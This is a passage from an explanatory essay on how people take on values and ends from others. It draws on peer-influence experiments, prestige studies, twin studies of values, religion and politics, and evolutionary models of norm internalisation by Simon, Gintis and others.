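Cohen and Prinstein also found that, in public, socially anxious boys went along with unpopular classmates about as much as with popular ones, while boys who weren't anxious followed only the popular ones. This difference was not significant in private. Perhaps anxiety makes people conform outwardly to almost anyone, while their private answers depend on admiration. But the private data are too noisy to show that the public and private sessions really differed in this way.

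The experiment also doesn't separate admiration from fear. Cohen and Prinstein chose popular students who were mostly well liked, but they note that popularity among teenagers resembles dominance and goes along with using aggression to get one's way. They suspect that popular students whom others dislike would have less influence. Another experiment could compare these feared students with well-liked students who aren't especially popular, and test whether the feared students lose more of their influence in the private session.

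Boys also differ in how easily others sway them. *Susceptibility to Peer Influence* (Prinstein, Brechwald and Cohen, 2011) used boys' performance in an experiment to identify those most at risk of picking up bad behaviour from peers. Other research suggests that peers also affect how helpful adolescents are, how hard they work at school and how prejudiced they are. Cohen and Prinstein propose repeating the experiment with popular classmates who favour helping. Researchers could then test whether boys meant what they said by giving them a chance to help a stranger anonymously, which is more practical than testing their stated views on drugs, since researchers can't offer drugs to schoolboys.

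### Do people like what admired people like?

Taste should be a clearer test than teenage bravado, because people can look at a picture or eat a biscuit alone, and can like it without any further purpose.

Jiménez and Mesoudi describe several studies of this kind. In one, Acerbi and Tehrani (2018) asked people how much they liked various quotations. Attributing a quotation to someone famous, such as Vincent van Gogh, rather than to an invented person called Winston Perkins made no detectable difference. People's ratings depended on how appealing the quotation had seemed without any name. Readers can easily judge a quotation for themselves, and they had nothing to gain by liking the right one. Some may also have assumed that Winston Perkins was a distinguished man they hadn't heard of.

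Verpooten and Dewitte (2017) got a different result with art. They showed portraits of women to art experts and laypeople, and told some people in each group that the pictures came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The laypeople preferred the more attractive faces and took little notice of the museum. The experts appreciated the portraits more when told they came from the museum, apparently because this made them admire the artists more.

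So admiration can affect how much people appreciate a thing, at least among those who take the subject seriously. The museum's name may have suggested to the experts that the portraits were worth studying, so they looked harder and found more to enjoy. Or the pleasure may have come from the thought of the artist. The researchers could have tested this by admitting a week later that the museum had never owned the portraits and asking for new ratings. Experts who had found something in the pictures should still like them, while the rest should lose interest, as people often do when a celebrated painting turns out to be a forgery.

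Verpooten found in another study that most people preferred artworks showing living things, such as a pig, to artworks showing objects, such as a chair, but that the greatest experts preferred the objects. The experts may have acquired this taste from years among people who had it. But people who already prefer objects may also be more likely to become art experts, and comparing experts with laypeople can't rule this out.

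Experts followed prestige more than beginners did, which may seem surprising because beginners have more to learn. A study of attractiveness by Little and colleagues (2015) suggests the opposite pattern. Women aged 16 to 25 rated a man's face more highly if it appeared beside a woman with a high popularity score, and older women didn't. But many of the older women were rating men much younger than themselves, which could have hidden an effect. The younger women may also have drawn a reasonable conclusion about a man whom a popular woman had chosen, without any change in their taste in men.

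Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that people rely on prestige when a matter is important to them and hard to judge. A layperson can easily say which face is prettier and cares little whether a museum agrees, while an expert may find quality harder to assess and care more about getting it right.

If that is correct, people may often turn to admired figures after they have started something rather than before. The Jenu Kuruba of South India, who collect wild honey, learn in roughly this order. Demps and colleagues (2012) report that boys learn to climb the trees at six to nine and to cut the combs at 16 to 21. They learn most of what they know from fathers, brothers and other older relatives, but successful collectors become more important as the boys get older. These are skills, and the boys may not love collecting honey. Still, a boy who takes up skating because of an impressive stranger may likewise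 be less typical than one who starts because his brother left a board in the garage.

### What makes a borrowed taste last?

Chilli burns, and few small children like it. A girl may start eating it because her older cousins do, though at first it only hurts her mouth and perhaps earns her some respect. Years later she puts it on her eggs even when she is alone. By then she may be eating it because she has come to enjoy the taste rather than to copy her cousins.

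The Rescorla-Wagner formula shows how this could work. Suppose the value of 2 that the boy gave to skating after watching the older boy is only a cached value, with a learning rate of 0.2. If he enjoys skating and each session is worth 6 to him, its value rises to 2.8, 3.44 and 3.95 over the first three sessions and reaches about 5.6 after ten. If he is bored and bruised and the sessions are worth nothing, it falls to 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02, and to about 0.2 after ten. The older boy's example got him to start skating, but after ten sessions the value he gives it depends almost entirely on his own experience.

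If skating had instead become an end in Rigoli's sense, each session would be worth 2 simply because it was skating, and ten dull sessions wouldn't reduce that value. So the best evidence that someone had taken on an end from a person they admire would be that they persist at something that neither pleases them nor impresses anybody. The boy who spent more than a year failing at one skateboard trick looks a little like this, but he had presumably enjoyed plenty of other skating, and he may have had friends cheering him on.

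Practice could also preserve a value without making it enjoyable to act on. Cohen and Prinstein suggest that a boy may first do something aggressive or risky to fit in, and later come to see it as part of who he is. After voting out a harmless classmate, he may feel uncomfortable until he decides that the classmate deserved it. He may also conclude from what he has done that he is a hard person, much as a child who drew for a prize concludes that she drew because of the prize. Other people may start to call him a troublemaker, and he may come to agree. The experiment lasted only one session, so it didn't test any of this.

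Attitudes that people never act on should be more fragile. A boy who decides in a chat room that he'd accept a joint may not be offered one for years, so he has no experience of his own to strengthen or correct the attitude. If three strangers could shift his answers that far in one sitting, three others could probably shift them back. The change was real enough to last after he logged off, but it had to last only a few minutes.

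People sometimes still admire a skill after it has become much less useful. Von Rueden and colleagues (2008) studied a village of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, where hunting was becoming less important. Villagers still respected good hunters, but when the community met to settle a dispute, education and fluent Spanish gave a man more influence and hunting skill no longer did. This resembles Mill's example of money, since hunters presumably first earned respect by bringing home meat. But hunting hadn't disappeared, and people can respect a hunter without wanting to hunt. The evidence would be stronger if young men who could buy their food still took up hunting because they admired the old hunters, and continued after those men had died.

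Cohen and Prinstein couldn't follow the boys in their experiment for long, because they had to tell them afterwards that the classmates were invented. But telling them could have served as a devaluation test, because a boy who knew that no popular student had given those answers no longer had his reason for thinking that such answers would make him acceptable. The researchers could have asked him the same questions a month later. If his answers had returned to what they were before the experiment, he had probably adopted the standard for the sake of the people he thought were behind it. If they hadn't, he might have made the standard his own, or he might still have assumed that popular boys give such answers. The researchers could have checked for that assumption by asking him.

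## How much do genes, parents and peers explain of adult values?

In Cohen and Prinstein's chat room experiment, invented classmates changed boys' answers for a few minutes. Nobody can run an experiment like that for twenty years, so researchers studying what shapes adult values mostly compare relatives, especially twins.

### How twin studies separate genes from upbringing

Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in some respect, genes probably explain the extra resemblance.

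The usual method divides the differences between people into three shares. A is the share due to genes. C is the share due to surroundings that twins have in common, such as their parents. E is the share due to everything that makes even identical twins differ, including errors of measurement. Identical twins share all of A and C, so the correlation between them, rMZ, equals A + C. Fraternal twins share C but only half of A, so their correlation, rDZ, equals A/2 + C. It follows that

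A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.5 in how much they value honesty, and fraternal twins at 0.3. Then A = 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, C = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and E = 0.5. This means that genes account for 40% of the differences between these people, not 40% of any one person's honesty. In *Heritability*, Byrnes gives the example of arms. Genes build them but explain little of the variation in how many arms people have, because most of it presumably comes from accidents.

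The formulas assume that people don't treat identical twins more alike just because they are identical. Studies of families where the parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical broadly support this assumption. Studies of twins who grew up apart also give similar results. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) cites one that put the genetic share of conservatism at 56%.

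The formulas also assume that couples are no more alike than strangers, which is false for political values. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. If partners have similar genes, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation. If the twins share 60%, correlations of 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins could arise with A at 0.5 and C at 0. The formulas would instead give a C of 0.1, wrongly attributing a tenth of the differences to the home.

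A third assumption is that the effects of genes simply add up. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, found that identical twins correlated at 0.49 in how much they valued achievement, but same-sex fraternal twins at only 0.04. From these figures, the formulas give an A of 0.90 and a C of −0.41, which is impossible because a share cannot be negative. Some genes may matter only in combination, which would make fraternal twins less alike because they share far fewer combinations than single genes. Chance may also have lowered the same-sex fraternal correlation, since opposite-sex fraternal twins correlated at 0.20.

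### Estimates for values, religion and politics

To avoid some of these problems, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath studied parents as well as 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Everyone judged how much they resembled people in short descriptions, such as someone who likes to be in charge. The answers covered eight broad values, including benevolence, security and pleasure. On average, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, and influences that twins didn't share accounted for 65%. Children don't answer questionnaires very consistently, and correcting for this changed the figures to 37% and 50%.

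*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. The statistically significant estimates of how much genes explain differences in people's values ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. Leaving out the other estimates probably makes the lower end too high. Family members' shared environment generally had weaker effects than genes.

In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness*, Koenig, McGue and colleagues (2005) asked twins with an average age of 33 how religious they were now and how religious they had been when younger. According to the summary in Discover's *Heritability of religiosity*, the correlation for past religiousness was 0.69 between identical twins and 0.59 between fraternal twins. For current religiousness, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.42. For conservatism, Schwabe and colleagues report an average from several groups of twins. Researchers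 estimated the shares in the table with fuller models than the three formulas.

| What researchers measured | Genes | Shared surroundings | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight values at ages 7 to 11 | 26% | 9% | 65% |
| Religiousness in adolescence, as adults recalled it | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Religiousness at about 33 | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Conservatism | 40% | 18% | 42% |

The family home seems to matter much less for adults' religiousness than for adolescents'. But the twins were remembering their adolescence, which may exaggerate the difference, since two brothers who remember going to church every Sunday may both conclude that they used to be religious. Going to church also depends partly on what the family does. A Danish study, *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society*, found that genes had less influence on social aspects of religiousness, such as church attendance,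 than on other aspects.

Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, used data on twins from throughout childhood and adolescence, rather than relying on memory, along with data on a separate group of adults. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The influence of the family and other shared surroundings grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. Among people in their early twenties who had left home, genes had a sizeable influence. Many teenagers may therefore hold their parents' politics only while they live with them. Altruism may follow a similar pattern, since *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* cites research in which genes tended to explain more of the differences in altruism at older ages.

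The pattern isn't universal. The 2025 study by Kandler, Instinske and Bell covered 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. The researchers asked, for example, whether obedience and discipline are the keys to a good life. They expected the genetic share of such attitudes to rise with age, but found no significant rise. For attitudes to authority, influences that only twins shared were even larger among adults than among adolescents. The measures were rough, though, with just four questions on each attitude.

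### How much do children resemble their parents?

In the study of 7- to 11-year-olds, the correlation between a parent's score on a value and the child's averaged only about 0.12, so knowing how much a mother values benevolence barely helps predict how much her son does. Genes alone could produce most of this resemblance. A child gets half of each parent's genes, so a genetic share of 26% implies a correlation of up to about 0.13. In their full analysis, the researchers estimated that parents' direct influence accounts for about 1% of the differences between children.

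Yet the two generations broadly agree on values. On a scale from 1 to 6, children rated benevolence about 4.8 and power about 2.4, while their mothers rated them 4.6 and 2.4. Across all eight values, the average ratings of children and mothers correlate at about 0.82. A child's priorities would therefore look fairly similar to those of a randomly chosen German mother. Most of the agreement between a mother and her own child comes from priorities that nearly everyone in the study shares, and very little comes from their particular family.

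Kandler and colleagues suggest that parents teach children the values that a society needs, such as caring about others. If so, shared culture could explain most of this common ranking. But innate drives could also explain it, because people everywhere may be born inclined to care about those close to them. A study in one country can't show how much each contributes.

Parents might also influence their children without making them alike. One twin may admire her father's piety while the other finds it stifling. Their father would have shaped both attitudes, but a twin study would count the difference between them as part of E. Parents also choose where to live and who to spend time with, partly because of their own inherited tastes. Kandler and colleagues found some evidence that such choices affect children, but the average effect was again about 1%.

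### Harris on peer groups

In *Where Is the Child's Environment?* (1995), Judith Rich Harris argued that parents have little lasting effect on children's personalities, and that children learn to be members of a society mainly from their peer groups. She thought children learn separately how to behave at home and outside it, and that they carry what they learn outside into adulthood. They identify with a group of other children and adopt its norms. For example, the children of immigrants often speak their parents' language at home but end up talking like their classmates.

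The small parental share fits her theory well, but the evidence that peers shape values instead is much weaker. Twins often have the same classmates, so if peer groups make their members alike, this should show up in C. Among the German children, the surroundings that twins shared, apart from their parents, explained only about 7% of the differences, or 10% after correction for measurement error. Kandler and colleagues think these surroundings may include peer influences. The influence of peers could then be larger than the direct influence of parents, but it would still be small.

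Harris could reply that twins often have different friends, or play different roles in one group. She thought that groups can make their members more different as well as more alike. In that case, peers would contribute to E, which is large. But according to Byrnes, a 2000 review by Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron found that measured differences in siblings' relationships with friends, parents and teachers had no effects distinguishable from zero. Crude measures might have missed important friendships. Still, it would be a mistake to credit peers with everything that genes and parents leave unexplained.

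### Trying things and keeping what suits

Byrnes thinks people try many ways of living and keep those that appeal to them. Almost everyone tries being dishonest or vain at some point, and by adulthood a person has had about 200,000 hours to find out whether such behaviour suits them. On this view, parents have little lasting influence because their children eventually discover what they like. This would also explain why genes often matter more once people leave home and can act on their own tastes.

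There is some direct evidence that temperament affects values. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) calculated a score from genetic variants connected with neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood, and found that people's scores were related to which values they put first. This result fits Byrnes's account, but it doesn't show that these people had tried other values and given them up.

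People can only stick with things they have encountered. A child who grows up in Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, whatever their genes. Someone who would love needlework may never try it. Byrnes uses this idea to explain why the home strongly affects some outcomes. He cites research showing that shared surroundings have a strong effect on which religion or political party people belong to, but not on how conservative they are overall. People often stay with the party or religion they started with and find a place within it that suits them.

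Most twin studies of values may miss much of what people learn from others, because they measure how much someone values tradition but not which tradition. A devout Catholic and a devout Muslim could get the same score, although they want very different things and learned to want them from different people.

Byrnes writes that as a teenager he copied the music, films and games of an older sibling he thought was extremely cool. It took him many years to admire his sibling less and drift back to the nerdier interests that came naturally to him. If he is right about the cause, imitation can shape someone's interests for years without fixing them permanently. But he can't know what he would have liked without his sibling, which is also why he warns readers against explaining themselves by their childhoods.

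E is about 40% for adults' religiousness and conservatism, which is a difficulty for Byrnes. If people settle on whatever suits their nature, identical twins should end up with very similar values, since they start with the same genes and nearly always the same home. Byrnes attributes E partly to measurement error and chance biological differences. Luck also contributes, as when one twin makes a friend who introduces her to her future husband.

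Imitation could be part of that luck. One identical twin might spend an afternoon watching an impressive skater while his brother is elsewhere. But E would be just as large if the twins differed because one had won more praise. To test whether imitation plays a part, researchers could ask young identical twins whom they admire, then see whether each twin's values later move towards those of the people he named.

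A large genetic share doesn't rule out learning. Suppose sociable children get more smiles when they help, and so come to value kindness more. They learned this value through reward, but because identical twins are about equally sociable, twin studies count the result as genetic.

### What everyone copies

Suppose every child in a country learns from adults to care about honesty, which adds two points to everyone's score. The correlations between twins depend only on differences between people, so they don't change, and neither do A, C and E. Similarly, if everyone in a country learns the same native language, a twin study there will find no differences in native language to explain.

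Twin studies can miss large effects of environment, even on a strongly heritable trait like height. *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation* (2021) points out that the average height of Japanese people rose by three to four inches in about thirty years. The population's genes can't have changed much in that time.

Values and customs can change just as fast. Byrnes points out that most American women stopped breastfeeding within a generation in the mid-twentieth century, and that breastfeeding later became more common again. He also mentions the rapid change in attitudes to gay people. Genes can't explain either change. But breastfeeding is weak evidence for learned ends, since mothers may have cared about their babies' health all along and changed their minds about which milk was better. The change in attitudes to gay people looks more like a change in values, though it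 doesn't show whether people copied others, wanted their approval, or met gay people and came to like them.

Adoption studies can separate culture from genes better than studies of ordinary families. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that when families live together, culture passed from parents to children can look exactly like genetic inheritance in the data. But Byrnes notes that most adoption studies compare homes within one country and social class. A child who moves from one comfortable German home to another encounters much the same culture. A better test would be to compare the adult values of children adopted abroad with those of people in their birth and adoptive countries. If their values resembled those of people in their adoptive country, this would be evidence of learning that a twin study in either country would miss.

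### When do values settle?

Children have recognisable priorities well before adolescence. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam asked 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins about their values. In a German study, the values of 7- to 11-year-olds formed much the same pattern as their parents'. Children who cared most about excitement, for example, tended to care less about security.

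What people care about most still changes between childhood and middle age, or at least differs between generations. The German children rated pleasure about 4.8 out of 6, while their parents rated it 3.6. The parents cared more about making their own decisions. Since researchers questioned both generations at the same time, they can't say whether the parents had valued pleasure as much when they were nine.

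Adults seem to change less, and surveys can exaggerate how much they do change. Someone may answer a vague question differently a year later even though their attitude is the same. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* argues that political attitudes are much more stable than many researchers have thought, and that measurement error has hidden some of this stability. Studies that compared people's answers over one to five years, or asked them to recall the past, found correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 between earlier and later religiousness. Correlations of that size still allow for many people becoming noticeably more or less religious.

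A high correlation can also hide a change that everyone shares, because people may keep the same rank within the group while the whole group's values shift. The 2025 German study cites research in which support for authority and for inequality between groups tended to increase with age. Generational differences seemed to matter more for support for authority than for support for inequality, so the times people live through may affect support for authority as well as their age. Individual experiences can also change adults' values, and Kandler and colleagues cite several studies in which people adjusted their priorities after life events.

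## Would natural selection build a mind that copies other people's ends?

If people can take on new ends by watching others, natural selection either favoured this ability or at least did not remove it. This is a little surprising, because genes spread when they help their carriers survive and have children, and someone who values chess or an ancestral diet for its own sake will spend effort on it even when it helps with neither. It would seem less risky to be born wanting food, safety and company and to treat everything else as a means.

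An evolutionary argument can show what an ability to copy other people's ends would have to be good for, and when it would do more harm than good. Showing that people do copy ends takes other evidence, because many abilities that would have been useful never evolved.

### Why want a means for itself?

A perfect planner would have no use for learned ends. It would pursue money or allies whenever they led to something it was born wanting, and stop as soon as they didn't. Rigoli suggests that people can't do this because planning takes too much computation. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million. Hunting was probably no simpler for our ancestors. If money brings food and comfort in most situations, the brain can avoid nearly all of this work by pursuing money regardless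 of the situation.

But this can work without money becoming an end. Programmers often break a long task into subgoals, so that the program only has to plan as far as the next one. Rigoli points out that a subgoal is still a means, as when someone wants to become a businessman only in order to be rich. Such a person has to remember what the subgoal is for and occasionally check that it still serves that purpose, but this takes far less effort than planning everything from scratch. The effort of planning therefore explains why people rely on simple aims, but gives them only a weak reason to value those aims for their own sake.

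Byrnes's explanation is that people often know something would be good for them in the long run but aren't motivated enough to do it. He mentions that people who can't feel pain, because of leprosy or a rare condition they were born with, are often remarkably careless with their bodies, even though they know injuries will cause them trouble later. Pain makes everyone else avoid injury for its own sake. Similarly, an ideal planner could explore whenever it expected to learn something useful, but a toddler can't plan that far ahead and needs curiosity.

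On this view, the drawback of wanting a means for its own sake is that people go on wanting it when it is no use to them. The benefit is that they don't neglect it through forgetfulness or laziness. Byrnes explains Approval Reward this way. In a small band whose members depend on one another, people who are liked get company, help and support for their plans, but often long after the favor that earned them. Someone who sought approval only when he could see what it would bring him would miss many of these benefits.

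Pain, curiosity and a wish for approval can be innate because injury, ignorance and unpopularity have harmed people for a very long time. Natural selection can't build in a desire to follow a particular recipe or marriage rule, because these differ from place to place and can change within a few generations. Gintis (2003) argues in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* that animals pursue whatever their reward function favours rather than trying to have as many descendants as possible, and that natural selection adjusts this function slowly. On his account, once culture began to change people's lives quickly, their inherited wants no longer matched what helped them survive and have children. People whose wants could change with the culture around them would then have done better.

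### Practices that nobody understands

Copying other people's ends is most useful when the benefits of pursuing them are hard to see. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days before they eat it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, so a clever cook might decide that the other steps were unnecessary. Her family would seem fine at first, and the remaining cyanide might make them ill only years later.

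A cook who cared about preparing manioc properly wouldn't take the shortcut. Byrnes makes a similar point about social norms, many of which probably exist for good reasons that aren't obvious. Rigoli and Lennon add that ends taken from other people reflect the experience of many, so they are more likely to lead to food, safety and other innate rewards than ends a person develops alone.

But the cook could also copy the whole recipe as a means to good food, trusting her mother's way even if she doesn't know why it works. Rigoli and Lennon make this point about an experiment by Derex and colleagues, in which successive "generations" of participants passed on techniques for solving a problem. The techniques improved, although the participants understood little about why they worked. Their goal throughout may simply have been to do well at the task.

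Copying the recipe as a means also makes it easier to stop. If traders bring a variety of manioc without the poison, a cook who only wants safe food can give up the grating once she hears about it, while a cook who values the recipe for itself will keep spending days on it for nothing. So copying an end is an advantage only if people who copy the same thing as a means would too often give it up when they should have carried on.

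### When does copying an end pay?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copied activity has a 70% chance of bringing a benefit of 4 and a 30% chance of doing harm of 6. Someone who copies it as an end always does it, and averages 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. Someone who copies it as a means judges each case. She avoids 90% of the harmful cases, but she also skips 70% of the beneficial ones because she can't see the benefit or lacks the motivation. She averages 0.7 × 0.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.66, so copying the activity as an end is better in this example.

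If the activity fails 40% of the time instead of 30%, copying it as a means becomes better than copying it as an end. Copying it as an end yields 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, and copying it as a means yields 0.72 − 0.24 = 0.48. The two are equal at a failure rate of about 34%. Even at the original failure rate of 30%, copying it as a means would be better if people neglected less than about 58% of the useful cases.

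Most learned ends are probably less rigid than this. The boy at the skate park might lose interest if skating bored him, even though he got the interest from somebody else. The table also includes a person who copies the activity as an end but gives it up in half of the cases where it fails.

| How the person copies the activity | Average if it fails 30% of the time | Average if it fails 40% of the time |
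|---|---|---|
| As an end, whatever happens | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| As a means | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| As an end, but drops half of the failures | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| As an end, but drops half of the failures and 60% of the useful cases | 0.22 | −0.24 |

When experience is a good guide, people do best with ends that experience can correct. Experience is a poor guide to preparing manioc, because grating it is tedious and skipping that step seems harmless. A cook who learned from experience would drop useful steps too, as in the last row. Natural selection should therefore favour ends that resist correction mainly where people can't tell from their own experience what is good for them. Something would also have to keep these ends from fading, and other people's approval is an obvious candidate.

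These numbers show only that natural selection could favor either way of copying. To estimate the failure rate, researchers could list the practices people in a small-scale society copy from one another and measure how each affects health and the number of surviving children. The list would have to include practices people have since abandoned, because those that last are probably better than average.

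An experiment could estimate how often people neglect a useful practice. Researchers could give families a water filter whose benefits they can't see or taste, explain the health benefits to all of them, and teach a random half to also see clean water as part of keeping a good home. After a year, they could compare how many families in each group still used the filter. They could then make the well safe, tell everyone, and see who kept filtering. But they would first have to check that the lessons had led families to value clean water for its own sake, and not just because they thought the researchers would approve. Even good figures from living people wouldn't show how often copied practices failed when the ability to copy ends was evolving.

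### Simon's docility and Gintis's gene

In 1990 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that natural selection favours "docility", a readiness to learn from other people and do as they recommend. Docile people learn a great deal they could never have worked out for themselves. Because they can't check all of it, they also accept some advice that helps others but harms themselves. Suppose the knowledge benefits a docile person by 10 units and the bad advice harms them by 3. They are still 7 units ahead of a neighbour who listens to nobody. Gintis describes this as hitchhiking, because altruistic norms spread along with norms that help the people who follow them.

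In Gintis's mathematical model of the idea, one gene determines whether a person can internalise norms. The gene reduces a person's fitness, here the number of children they can expect, by a fraction u. Someone with the gene can take on a useful norm, such as good hygiene or hard work, which multiplies fitness by 1 + t. The simulations used u = 0.05 and t = 0.3, so a person with the gene and the norm has a fitness of 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.235, compared with 1 for someone with neither. Children who inherit the gene are equally likely to copy either parent, and may also pick up the norm from other people.

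Once everyone has the gene and the norm, anyone born without the gene does worse, so its absence doesn't spread. Gintis couldn't fully prove this, but many simulations produced no exception. It is harder to explain how the gene became common. An early carrier who had the norm would probably have children with someone who had neither. Each child would have a one-in-two chance of inheriting the gene and, if it did, a one-in-two chance of taking on the norm. With two children per couple, that is an average of 0.5 children with both, or about 0.62 after allowing for the carrier's higher fitness. The combination would die out unless the norm roughly doubled fitness. Gintis suggests it could still have spread if the gene was useful for other reasons, if parents passed on the norm more than half of the time, or if people with the norm tended to marry each other.

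He then added an altruistic norm, which helps the group but reduces the fitness of anyone who follows it by a fraction s. This norm can last if s is smaller than γ, a measure of how strongly neighbours, rituals and schools win over people who didn't get the norm from their parents. Suppose nearly everyone is altruistic, s is 0.05 and γ is 0.3. The few selfish people have more children, but the others convert 30% of those who would have been selfish. Their number is therefore multiplied by 0.7 / 0.95, or about 0.74, each generation, and they gradually disappear.

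People may also notice that selfish neighbours do better and copy them. The altruistic norm lasts only if the strength of this tendency, α, is less than (γ − s) / (1 − γ). With the same numbers, that is 0.25 / 0.7, or about 0.36.

Nothing so far ensures that the costly norm helps the group. Gintis simulated 256 neighbouring groups of 100 people to see which norms would spread. Each group had its own norm, which could harm the group as easily as help it. About 5% of each group moved to a neighbouring one in each round, and other groups replaced any that died out. Within 100 rounds, more than 85% of people followed a costly norm, and no harmful norm survived. The tendency to copy successful people had fallen from an average of 25% to 9%, because it hurt groups even though it helped individuals.

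The result is less impressive than it looks, because following a norm lowered a person's fitness by at most 10%, while the best norms could double the fitness of everyone in the group. Benefits that large would make it easy for helpful norms to spread.

The model also assumes that people without the gene can never follow the useful norm, so nobody can copy hygiene as a means to an end. Gintis considers the objection that people could obey a norm when it benefits them and break it when it doesn't. He answers that people without the gene could imitate the others but don't want to, because their inherited wants no longer match what is good for them. Copying successful people wouldn't help them, because they would judge success by those same wants.

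This seems right for a norm that serves something people don't naturally want much, such as saving for the distant future. It is less convincing for hygiene, since nearly everyone already wants to avoid being ill, and someone who believes that washing prevents disease can wash for that reason. The model therefore shows that internalising a norm can be better than not following it, but not that it is better than following it as a means to something else.

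### Why would a selfish person join the hunt?

In Gintis's model people either have a norm or they don't. Later models let people weigh norms against their own material interests. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) simulated people who decide whether to join in group efforts and whether to punish others. A simple formula, though not their exact one, gives the idea:

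U = (1 − η) × π + η × v

U is how attractive an action is, π is its material payoff, v is the value the norm gives it, and η, between 0 and 1, is how much the person cares about the norm. Suppose joining a hunt has a material payoff of −2 for a man, and v is 5. If η is 0.4, U is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 5 = 0.8, so he goes. If η is 0.1, U is −1.3, so he stays at home.

Natural selection acts only on the −2, so we might expect η to fall to 0, but two things could prevent this. Groups in which most men hunt may do better than others, and men who stay at home may be punished. If the expected punishment is a loss of 3, even a completely selfish man does better by going. A man who cares about the norm will then go without having to work this out, so he won't occasionally stay at home because he misjudged his chances of escaping punishment.

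According to a press release from NIMBioS, the mathematical biology institute where Gavrilets worked, internalisation readily evolved when groups hunted, bred cooperatively or defended themselves against predators, and when they competed with other groups, for example over territory. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes these conditions as wide-ranging, but notes that the model assumes people can already learn norms by reinforcement. The simulations therefore suggest that natural selection can make learned norms matter more to people, but they don't show that anyone would take on an end just by watching others.

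A further problem is that punishing takes effort, so everyone would prefer to leave it to others. Gintis answers that the burden on each punisher can be very small when many people share it and few need punishing. Suppose each person loses 0.2 by cooperating, 80% of the group are willing to punish, and 5% of people shirk. If a punisher loses as much by imposing a penalty as the shirker loses from it, each punisher loses only 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.0125. A norm of punishing shirkers could therefore last in a group where a norm of always cooperating would be too great a burden.

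The lineage paper also suggests an advantage that people get only if they value a norm for itself. When sharing food is essential, it makes sense to choose partners who find sharing rewarding. A man who shares meat only while it benefits him is a risky partner, because one day it won't and he will stop. Being free to stop, which was an advantage for the cook with the safe manioc, is a disadvantage for someone who needs others to trust him. But nobody can see another person's motives directly, so selfish people can pretend to find sharing rewarding. A sincere person would have to show his commitment in ways that take too much sacrifice to fake. The argument also applies equally whether he learned to value sharing by copying others or from years of praise.

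Rigoli suggests that copying ends helps cooperation more directly, since people who want the same things have reason to work together. That depends on what they want. Two hunters who both care about feeding the village can share the work, but they become rivals if one copies the other's desire to be the best hunter in the village.

### Who benefits from the ends people copy?

Anyone who can change what a person wants can use that person. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out that this risk exists even within families. A mother is equally related to her son and her daughter, but the daughter shares only half of the genes that vary with a full brother, so natural selection gives his interests half the weight of her own. Suppose sharing food lowers the girl's reproductive success by 3 units and raises her brother's by 5. The mother gains because 5 is more than 3, but the girl loses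 because half of 5 is only 2.5. The mother would therefore do better if her daughter came to value sharing for its own sake, and natural selection should favour daughters who resist acquiring that value.

They disagree only when the brother's benefit is between one and two times the girl's cost. If the food were worth 7 to him, sharing would suit them both. Children and parents share many interests, so a child who accepted all of her parents' values might do better than one who accepted none. But she would do better still if she could reject the ones that mainly served her parents. A child shares far fewer interests with strangers, which supports Minsky's idea that evolution made children selective about whose values they adopt.

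People can also protect themselves by copying what others do rather than what they recommend. A chief who praises self-sacrifice from a safe distance should be less persuasive than one who goes first into battle. This protects them from hypocrites but not from sincere people who are mistaken.

Gintis asks why natural selection hasn't produced people who take on only the norms that are good for them. He replies that harmful norms have nothing obvious in common that people could evolve to detect. People often believe that immoral acts cause disease, for example, just as dirt does, and they can't examine every belief they grow up with. If a gene did protect people from one harmful norm, other harmful norms would replace it. His argument seems right for defences that depend on recognising a norm by its content, but a child can be wary of the people who teach a harmful norm without recognising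 that the norm is harmful.

Some people are hardly open to such influence. Sociopaths may help others when it suits them, without caring about the norm. One theory is that natural selection keeps a few sociopaths in every population because they prosper while they are rare but lose their advantage when they become common and others grow wary. Byrnes is sceptical, because people who live together for years learn one another's characters even when sociopaths are rare. He also points out that sociopathy is roughly as common as schizophrenia and profound autism, which probably weren't useful to hunter-gatherers either.

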